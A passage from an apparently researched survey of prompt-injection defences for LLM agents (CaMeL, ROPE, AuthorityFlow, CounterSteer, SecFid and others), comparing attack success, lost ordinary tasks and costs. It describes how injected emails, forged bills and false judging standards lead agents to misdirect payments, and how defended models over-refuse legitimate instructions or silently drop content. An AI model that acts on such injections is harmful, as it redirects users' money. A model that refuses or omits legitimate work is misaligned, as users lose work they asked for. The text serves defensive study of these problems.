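| CaMeL with policies | 0.7% | 2.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 5.6% | 82.6% | 73.6% |

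CaMeL can stop nearly all of these attacks, but it then completes only about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. MELON looks for tool calls that outside text caused, so it does poorly against these attacks, in which the user wanted the call anyway.

AuthorityFlow is the researchers' own method. Before the agent proposes any values, the software decides which fields of a tool result may determine which facts. For example, an account number might be allowed to come from a bank's protected record of a payee but not from a note attached to a transaction. When the agent proposes a call, a language model traces each value to the text behind it. The value passes only if that text supports it and comes from a permitted field. Without the permitted-field requirement, attack success on Qwen rose from 9.0 to 62.5 per cent.

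The method relies on a language model that has to read the attacker's text, and Wang and colleagues did not report tests of attacks aimed at that model. It also works best when a protected record holds the right value, but a new plumber's bill may be the only record of the account number.

### How ROPE traces a value

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) makes a similar decision with a fixed rule. It starts from the observation that computer systems can already establish who sent something. An email can carry a verified sender address, and a bank's transaction list records which account each payment came from. An attacker can claim to be the plumber in the text of an email, but cannot send it from the plumber's address if the mail system checks senders properly.

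ROPE accepts three origins for a sensitive value:

- the user's request, along with the user's own identity on the platform
- content from an authenticated source that the user named
- the user's own records, such as a list of past orders, but not text that other people wrote in them.

The user's choice of source matters as much as authentication. A signed advertisement has a verified source, but it can't supply a payment recipient unless the user asked the agent to use that advertisement.

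The defence works in four steps:

1. When developers set up the tools, a language model lists the arguments that could cause harm and gives each a default rule. The developers review the list. For a payment, the recipient must appear in the request or in content from a named source.
2. At the start of a task, a model called the router reads only the request and trusted account details, such as the user's contacts. It lists the sources the user named and can change a rule for this task.
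3. As the agent works, ordinary software labels each tool result according to the platform's record of who produced it. The software ignores what the text says about itself.
4. Before the agent changes anything or sends data out, the software checks every sensitive value and blocks the call if one fails. Calls that only read information always pass.

Suppose $Q$ contains the request and the user's identity, and $N_t$ contains everything the agent has received from named sources by step $t$. Under the default rule for payments, the software accepts a recipient $v$ only if

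$$v \text{ appears whole in some text } c \in Q \cup N_t.$$

"Whole" means that a name doesn't match if it appears only as part of a longer name. If a trusted text mentions `notevil.com`, the attacker's `evil.com` still fails.

The rules for a task stay fixed, but $N_t$ grows as the agent reads, so the agent can use values that nobody knew at the start. The agent also chooses its sequence of tool calls. This is the main practical difference from CaMeL, whose planner must write the whole program in advance.

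Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could have written never reaches an argument protected by such an origin rule. The proof assumes that the platform's sender labels are correct and that the list of sensitive arguments is complete. It also covers an indirect route, in which the agent writes the attacker's value into the user's records and later reads it back as trusted. Blocking this route requires every write to those records to pass a check at least as strict as the one applied when the value is later used.

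The check never interprets untrusted text, so the wording of an injection cannot change its decision about a given value. But the proof doesn't show that the agent chose the right value. If the plumber's email contains two account numbers, an injection elsewhere could cause the agent to use the wrong one.

### ROPE's results and what it refuses

On AgentDyn, where many tasks require the agent to act on what it finds, ROPE stopped nearly every fixed attack:

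| Model | Attack success without defence | With ROPE | Ordinary tasks completed without defence | With ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% | 0.3% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 0.3% | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.8% | 0.3% | 36.7% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 0.2% | 65.0% | 45.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT completed 18.3 per cent of ordinary tasks and CaMeL completed none. ROPE's advantage was largest when the request named an action but left the agent to look up a value. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, no attack succeeded against ROPE on any of the three models tested, even when AutoDojo optimised the injection.

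The fixed attacks used planted instructions, so these results don't directly measure protection against false data. The results should still carry over to protected arguments, because the check is the same however a value got into the call. Including ROPE in the comparison would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues did not include it.

ROPE's main drawback is that it rejects legitimate values. Across both benchmarks, 215 of 411 ordinary tasks failed, and 96 of the failures involved a blocked call. In 83 of those 96, the right value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. Another ten failed because the agent worded something differently from the request, such as the title of a calendar event.

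Security also depends on how well the router judges which rules to relax. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, and attacks on AgentDyn succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. With three cheaper routers, that rate rose to between 1.6 and 5.8 per cent because they relaxed too many rules. Forbidding the router to relax any default rule brought the rate to zero for all of them, but the agent then completed only 15.0 to 18.3 per cent of ordinary tasks with the cheaper routers.

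### ROPE and the plumber's bill

Suppose the user says, "Pay the bill the plumber emailed me", and the plumber's address is in the user's contacts. The router can list that address as a named source. The result then depends on how the account number arrives:

| Where the account number appears | ROPE's decision |
|---|---|
| In an email from the plumber's verified address | Allows the payment |
| In an email from another address, signed with the plumber's name | Blocks it |
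| In an email from the plumber's own address, after an attacker has taken over the account | Allows it |
| On a web page or in a file with no verified author | Blocks it, even if the bill is genuine |

The first row improves on CaMeL's payment policy, which blocks payments to everyone, including the honest plumber. Better checking of the email can't remove the limit in the third row, so the agent would need confirmation from another source, such as a phone call.

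The last row describes a failure that Ma and colleagues report. A user asked the agent to visit an electricity company's website, fetch the bill and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the downloaded bill, so ROPE blocked the payment. It would also have blocked a forged number in the same file. The user had named the website, but ROPE had no proof of who had written the bill. A request that mentions only "my inbox" has a similar problem, since an inbox can contain messages from anyone.

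Like CaMeL's payment policy, ROPE's rules for these benchmarks protect a payment's recipient but not its amount. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false "correction" raises the recorded total, and the agent sends the right person too much money. ROPE's matching rule fits this case poorly because the agent calculates the amount, so the correct figure may not appear in any source. A spending limit, like the one in Progent's example policy, would at least cap the loss.

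### Changing the standard of judgement

An attacker can also change how the model judges the facts without changing the facts or the task. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, January 2026) gives the example of a spam filter. The attacker writes in an email that only messages with active links now count as spam. The model still tries to filter spam, but it lets through a scam that contains no links.

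They tested this on spam, toxic comments and negative reviews. The injected text presented a false standard and reasoned from it to the wrong answer, without ordering the model to give that answer. The table compares it with a conventional injection that combines several known tricks:

| Task | StruQ, conventional attack | StruQ, false standard | SecAlign, conventional attack | SecAlign, false standard |
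|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 18.1% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 15.2% |
| Negative reviews | 11.0% | 56.1% | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Spam | 16.5% | 58.9% | 12.2% | 55.3% |

The researchers added a second trusted instruction, such as one to answer in a set format, to check that the model was still doing its original job. Gemma-3-27B followed the format in 98 per cent of cases under the new attack and in at most 49 per cent under conventional attacks.

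Training against injections gives less protection when the attacker argues instead of giving orders. But SecAlign still stopped most of these attacks on two of the three tasks, so Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the attacks as invisible to such training. One conventional attack, which gradually changes the subject, succeeded even more often against SecAlign on spam, at 84.8 per cent. The false standard is also close to an instruction, because it gives the model a rule to apply. The experiments covered only classification, not agents with tools.

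The attack still reduced the model's attention to the trusted instruction, though by less than conventional attacks did. Defences that control attention, such as Heads of Security, may therefore help against it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Provenance checks help less when false data affects the model's own judgement, because that judgement doesn't come from any one source. Suppose the user tells the assistant to pay the plumber if the price seems reasonable, and an attacker plants the false claim that emergency repairs normally cost 2,000 euros. The claim would affect only the assistant's opinion of the price, and the money would still go to the right account. A fixed limit of 200 euros would stop the payment because it doesn't depend on the assistant's opinion.

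### When the user tells the agent to obey

With delegated authority, the document does contain instructions, but the user may want the agent to follow them. In 36 of the 180 cases in Russinovich's AgentDojo tests, the user made a request of this kind, such as asking the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 80.6 per cent of these 36 cases, about twice the rate in the other cases. With the CounterSteer defence, attacks still succeeded in 14 of the 36.

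It's not clear that an internal defence should stop all of these attacks. The signal that CounterSteer suppresses was weak or absent when the user had granted the document authority, and in a control test it responded to the grant and not just to the mention of instructions. If the model represents permission in this way, a stronger edit might make it disobey the user. SecAlign showed a small version of this problem. It failed six ordinary tasks, and in two of them it refused legitimate instructions in a tool result.

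ROPE ties the authority to a named person. In one task that Ma and colleagues describe, John has emailed instructions for updating a code repository, and the user asks the agent to follow them. DRIFT blocked the first step because it wasn't in the plan. A design that hid untrusted text from the planner couldn't find John's email. ROPE let the agent read the email and carry out the steps, checking the sensitive values as it went.

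This matches how people usually delegate, but verifying the sender doesn't establish how much the user meant to allow. Suppose the user says "do what the plumber's email says", and an attacker who controls the plumber's account asks for the whole mailbox. The default rule for emails would accept any recipient address in that message. ROPE is stricter about some irreversible actions. For example, it won't delete a repository unless the user's request identifies which one.

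In other requests, the user lets a document that anyone could have edited determine the decision. Seven of the fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE exploited such requests. The legitimate value and the attacker's came from the same source, so checking a value's origin could not distinguish them. Ma and colleagues suggest that users make their requests more specific. The alternative is to have a language model infer what the user meant, which would again give the attacker a model to manipulate.

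### Combining an internal edit with provenance checks

CounterSteer and ROPE fail against different kinds of attack. In the held-out tests, argument manipulation accounted for 10 of the 11 attacks that got past CounterSteer on GPT-OSS-20B, and 13 of the 16 on Qwen3-30B. Many such attacks need an account number or address that ROPE would reject.

CounterSteer might prevent many of the attacks that ROPE misses. Of the 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE, 23 affected only the agent's reply to the user, for example by making the agent recommend a particular hotel. Another 21 put harmful content in an otherwise permitted call. In one, the user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and the article contained an instruction to send her a link. ROPE allowed the message because the user had named Alice and ROPE had no rule for the message's text. An edit that weakened the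 instruction could have stopped the agent from sending the link.

The combination might also help the agent finish its work during an attack. ROPE blocks a bad payment only after the agent tries to make it. If the internal edit kept the agent on the user's task, the agent would have fewer blocked calls to recover from.

Russinovich recommends combining the two but did not test the combination, and nobody else seems to have published a test of it. The nearest result comes from Wang and colleagues, who added AuthorityFlow to existing defences. Planted instructions still rarely succeeded, and argument manipulation fell substantially. But none of the defences in their main comparison edits a model's hidden states.

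*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more distant comparison, from tests in which attackers tried to extract secrets. A fixed filter on the model's output prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. Without the filter, a combination of defences that relied on the model still allowed some leaks but made the worst one much less severe. An internal edit might give similar partial protection for the text of messages, where ROPE has no fixed rule to apply.

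The two defences could also interfere with each other. ROPE compares values character by character, and CounterSteer sometimes changes characters. On GPT-OSS-20B, steering caused eight ordinary AgentDojo tasks to fail, and in three of them the model had replaced a normal space with a narrow one that looks almost the same. If that happened inside the plumber's account number, ROPE could block the correct payment. Converting such characters to a standard form before the check would fix this fault, but only a test of both defences together would show whether there are others.

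## What each approach costs

Developers have to weigh a defence's protection against the time and compute it uses, the ordinary tasks it disrupts, the access to the model it needs and the engineering it takes. CaMeL is slow and leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished, but it works with models that anyone can rent. Editing hidden states adds almost no delay but requires control of the model's weights.

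### Running costs

CaMeL doesn't necessarily need more model calls than an ordinary agent. To pay the plumber's bill, an ordinary agent makes three calls, one each to read the email, make the payment and write the closing message. CaMeL could do it in two, one to write the program and one to extract the details from the email, but in practice it needs more. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a rival defence, attributes most of CaMeL's overhead to repeated rounds of writing code.

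The table gives the average time per AgentDojo task from that paper and from *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents another rival and measured times while the agents were under attack:

| Agent's model | Source | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | *ToolFence* | 6.3 s | 81.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | *AttriGuard* | 11.5 s | 165.5 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | *AttriGuard* | 14.2 s | 105.4 s |

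CaMeL took 7 to 14 times as long as the undefended agent. Both papers were written by people who had a reason to make CaMeL look bad, but their results are similar.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) found that CaMeL raised GPT-4o's average input per task from 3,764 tokens without a defence to 13,463 (3.6 times as many), and its average output from 303 to 1,843 (6.1 times). The median task used 1.8 times the input and 2.2 times the output, so a minority of tasks with very large increases pushes up the average. (The paper's text gives 2.82 and 2.73 for the median task, which doesn't match its table.) In the *AttriGuard* tests, CaMeL used 11 times the input and 28 times the output with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a developer can't assume that one model's overhead applies to another.

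A software boundary can be faster than this. ToolFence approves a tool call without a language model if the call matches a plan made in advance, and sends only the rest to a separate model for review. Agents took 10.3 seconds per task with ToolFence, compared with 6.3 seconds without a defence.

Steering adds even less overhead. Russinovich timed GPT-OSS-20B on 21 episodes. The model processed the prompt in 0.181 seconds with CounterSteer and 0.182 seconds without it, and generated text at the same speed with the same peak memory. Times varied by about 35 per cent between episodes, so the test could have missed a small delay, but not one as large as CaMeL's.

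Semantic Overlays require more computation, because every marked token passes through a small network at almost every layer. Penman measured the slowdown on one H100 processor with the whole passage marked in every prompt, which is a heavier load than most real traffic. Marking delayed the first token of the answer by 5 milliseconds for a short prompt on an idle server, and by 33 milliseconds for long prompts on a busy one. The server produced at most 6.6 per cent fewer tokens per second. These figures come from an optimised version that Penman has not yet released. It takes about 7 milliseconds per output token, while the public code takes about 32. Penman also switched off the reuse of cached prompts, which agents rely on heavily, so the slowdown with caching is unknown.

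A defence that relies on the model's internal states can still add a lot of computation. AGRI inserts a warning into the model's reasoning when a probe detects an injection. In Russinovich's tests, AGRI made the agent reread its sources so often that the prompt grew about tenfold.

### Ordinary tasks that fail

CaMeL's larger cost is the work it leaves undone. The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

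| Agent's model | No defence | CaMeL | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.6% | 74.2% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.7% | 63.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 38.0% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.0% | 62% |

The Claude results come from CaMeL's designers, as listed by Penman. The Gemini and Llama results come from *AttriGuard*. For GPT-4o, Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared their own undefended agent with a published result for CaMeL, because they could not fully reproduce it. The loss was even larger for GPT-4o-mini in the AutoDojo tests.

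Stronger models seem to lose less performance under the restrictions. In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent divides professional tasks among four specialists. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point. Better planners will probably reduce this loss further, but they can't remove the part that comes from tasks nobody can plan in advance.

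CounterSteer kept 93 to 100 per cent of benign utility on AgentDojo. For GPT-OSS-20B, it kept 94.4 per cent when Russinovich treated unusual spaces and dashes in the answers as ordinary ones, and 85.2 per cent without that correction. The correction is fair for an answer that a person will read, but less fair for a value that another program has to match exactly.

The losses are larger when the model has to reason about the edited text itself. Russinovich put questions from standard benchmarks inside tool results and applied the edit. GPT-OSS-20B still solved 91.2 per cent of school maths problems, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 81.0 to 70.2 per cent. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it fell from 67.2 to 52.0. The IFEval drop is partly expected, because the edit is meant to weaken instructions in tool results.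 The MMLU drop is more worrying. The model did as well as before when the correct option came first, but lost 9 to 12 points when it came later. In many of the failures, the model kept repeating the options and never answered. An assistant comparing price quotes from four plumbers might have similar trouble.

A developer also can't simply apply a stronger edit, because doing so can reduce benign utility further. On Qwen3-30B, raising the strength from 12 to 14 standard deviations increased the loss from 5.4 to 19.6 percentage points.

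Semantic Overlays lowered the AgentDojo score by only one point, from 90.7 to 89.7 per cent. Penman also gave defended and undefended models everyday requests that came with a text to work on, and had a language model compare their answers. A defence that changes nothing would win 50 per cent of the comparisons. Semantic Overlays won 51.2 per cent on Qwen3.5-9B and 45.7 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, where DefensiveTokens won 39.7 per cent and Meta-SecAlign 30.3 per cent.

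Defences that retrain the model can damage it even when the prompt contains no untrusted text. Shilov and colleagues tested this with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with and without five worked examples in the prompt:

| Defence | GPT-OSS-20B, no examples | GPT-OSS-20B, five examples | Llama-3.3-70B, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 68.3% | 56.3% |
| Heads of Security | 72.3% | 67.2% | 54.8% |
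| SecAlign | 71.6% | 59.4% | 16.1% |
| ASIDE | 71.7% | 52.1% | not tested |

The first column shows almost no damage, so a developer who tested only short questions would have missed the problem. Shilov and colleagues suspect that SecAlign and ASIDE learn patterns specific to their training data, which consists of single requests. Heads of Security trains on similar data but can adjust only 18,432 parameters on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 38 million for SecAlign and 21 billion for ASIDE. But a good exam score doesn't guarantee good performance as an agent, as Heads of Security's losses on AgentDyn showed.

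### What strict filters delete

Filters that remove suspicious text can reduce benign utility more than CaMeL does. On GLM-4.5-Air, the detector PIGuard stopped all 180 attacks in Russinovich's fixed test, but it also cut benign utility by 42 per cent. When the task was to summarise web pages, the strictest filters deleted every harmless page.

A more lenient filter can leave utility unchanged in normal use but lower it under attack. PromptGuard 2 did not reduce GPT-OSS-20B's utility when there was no attack, but when it found an injection it deleted the whole message, including facts the user needed. Utility under attack was 31 per cent with the filter and 55 per cent without any defence.

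Filters that rewrite a message instead of deleting it also make mistakes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built one from a language model, and it lowered GPT-4o's benign utility from 83.0 to 74.1 per cent. In one task, a user who had moved house wanted the agent to update the standing orders for the new landlord. A tool returned the user's own account number. Because the number was not the landlord's, the filter treated it as a possible attempt to redirect money and deleted it. This case contradicts the paper's report that the filter had no false positives.

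### SecFid and content that goes missing

Deleting the account number made a task fail visibly, but a model can also drop part of a document without anyone noticing. An ordinary security test will count this as a success because the model did not obey the injection. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to detect such omissions.

One task is to list every university that a document mentions. The document names universities in Illinois and Iowa, and the researchers insert the question "What state is Stanford University in?" The model can respond in three ways:

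- If it obeys the inserted question, its answer includes "California".
- If it treats the question as part of the document, it adds Stanford to the list.
- If it ignores the question, Stanford is missing.

Only the first response is a security failure, but the third is also wrong, because the document did mention Stanford. SecFid therefore reports two scores. Security is the share of cases in which the model does not obey the inserted text, and fidelity is the share in which it keeps the content that the task needs. The benchmark has 1,168 examples of translation, editing, extraction and counting. These are some of the results:

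| Model and defence | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, segment embeddings | 86.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ASIDE | 94.3% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no added defence | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added defence | 85.2% | 67.7% |

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens have almost the same security score but handle inserted text very differently. Hermon and colleagues tested both on 574 examples in which the undefended Llama model had obeyed the inserted text. With SecAlign, the model treated the text as data in 54 per cent of them and dropped it in 37 per cent. With DefensiveTokens, it treated the text as data in 27 per cent and dropped it in 60 per cent. None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting scored highly on both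 security and fidelity. Across seven commercial models, the highest reasoning setting raised security by an average of 12.6 points but left fidelity almost unchanged.

In 252 scenarios with agents, security was between 94 and 100 per cent, but fidelity was only 32 to 73 per cent. Low fidelity matters because legitimate documents often contain instructions. A plumber's bill might include the line "Please quote invoice 4471 with your payment", and a model that has learned to drop anything resembling an instruction could leave the number out.

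How much this matters depends on the deployment's purpose. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note on the same work, contrasts a translation service, which has to translate even suspicious sentences, with an agent that moves money, which may do better to ignore them.

Further training can reduce the loss of fidelity. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to prefer answers that kept the text over answers that dropped it, and to prefer either over answers that obeyed it. On editing tasks, which were not in the training data, fidelity rose from 46.5 to 83.2 per cent and security stayed above 99 per cent. This is one experiment on one small model, but it suggests that earlier training methods lost content because they didn't reward keeping it.

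SecFid's published results do not include CounterSteer, Heads of Security, Semantic Overlays or CaMeL. Penman found that a model could copy 500 marked passages exactly, which is encouraging, but copying a passage on request is easier than keeping every relevant sentence in a summary.

### Access to the model

Internal edits require access to the model's weights, so developers who use GPT or Claude through an API depend on the provider to make these edits. Providers are well placed to do this because API requests already mark which text came from a tool.

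A developer who switches to an open-weight model to get access to the weights may start with a model that resists injections less well. Shilov and colleagues cite tests in which Claude and GPT models resisted injections much better than the leading open-weight models. The developer would have to check that the edit more than makes up the difference.

The work must also be repeated for each new model, because CounterSteer's vector, layers and strength are specific to one model. Recording the hidden states and fitting the vector took Russinovich between 1 and 2.3 hours for the models with a clear record. Evaluation took longer, and the AgentDojo test alone took 12.2 hours for GLM-4.5-Air. The whole process for Llama-3.1-8B fit into one day. Training a set of Semantic Overlays takes about 32 hours on one processor. Penman also had to rebuild part of the training data for the second model, keeping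 only 263 of 494 planted instructions.

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent need no access to the model's weights, so a developer can replace the model and keep the same security policies. The success rate can change a lot with the model, though, as CaMeL's results show.

### Engineering and approvals

Most of the extra harness work for an internal edit is tagging spans, which the serving software often tracks already. Tagging gets harder when one result mixes trusted and untrusted text.

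CaMeL requires much more work from developers. Its planner writes code to process a tool's output before the tool has run, so someone has to document the exact format of every result. An ordinary agent can look at the output first. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to every tool in both of their benchmarks. They consider this a modest, one-time job, which seems reasonable for a fixed set of tools but less so for one that changes every week. Developers also have to replace the agent loop with CaMeL's interpreter and write a policy for each tool that can do harm.

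Some applications need extra work on the planner. Foerster and colleagues report that adapting CaMeL to computer use took about as much engineering as building earlier computer-use agents from scratch. Much of that work went into standing instructions for common events, such as cookie notices and failed clicks. Developers can reuse these instructions across tasks and improve them without weakening the security guarantee.

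Approvals shift some of the work to the user. If 200 of 1,000 tasks require an approval and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, the user spends 100 minutes on approvals. That could still be worthwhile when a policy would otherwise block a legitimate payment, because approving the plumber's account number is quicker than paying the bill by hand.

### A cost example for 1,000 tasks

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 tasks and nobody attacks it. The example makes these assumptions:

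- Token use per task is the average that Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured for GPT-4o.
- A million input tokens cost 2 euros and a million output tokens cost 10 euros. These are round numbers, not any provider's prices.
- The agent completes 83.0 per cent of tasks without a defence and 53.6 per cent with CaMeL.
- A fixed vector edit adds no tokens and keeps 94.4 per cent of the undefended agent's successes, as CounterSteer did on GPT-OSS-20B.
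- A person finishes each failed task by hand in five minutes, at 30 euros an hour. Each failure therefore costs 2.50 euros.

| | No defence | CaMeL | Vector edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 3.8 million | 13.5 million | 3.8 million |
| Output tokens | 0.3 million | 1.8 million | 0.3 million |
| Cost of tokens | €11 | €45 | €11 |
| Failed tasks | 170 | 464 | 216 |
| Cost of finishing them | €425 | €1,160 | €540 |
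| Total | €436 | €1,205 | €551 |

CaMeL adds about 770 euros, of which only 35 are for tokens and the rest is for the 294 additional tasks that a person has to finish. A better planner would therefore change the comparison much more than cheaper tokens would. If CaMeL lost only 12.4 percentage points, as it did with Claude 4 Sonnet, its extra cost would fall to about 345 euros.

CaMeL costs about 655 euros more per 1,000 tasks than the vector edit. On these assumptions, it is worth the money if, over those tasks, it prevents more than 655 euros of losses that the edit would have let through. Such losses might easily exceed that for an assistant that can pay bills, but probably not for one that only sorts newsletters.

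Setting up the edit costs little by comparison. If an hour on one processor costs 2 euros, the 32 hours of training for Semantic Overlays come to 64 euros per model, before testing and engineers' time. The table also leaves out waiting time. At the speeds in the *ToolFence* tests, running 1,000 tasks one after another would take 1.8 hours without a defence and 22.7 hours with CaMeL. The delay may not matter for work that runs overnight, but it would matter to a user waiting at a screen.

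The example has to combine results from different models, and nobody could apply the edit to GPT-4o without OpenAI's help. None of these studies compares CaMeL with an edit to the hidden states on the same model and hardware while measuring total tokens (including those of any helper models), time taken and tasks completed. Developers would also need SecFid scores for both methods, since a task can count as complete even when the agent has left something out without saying so.
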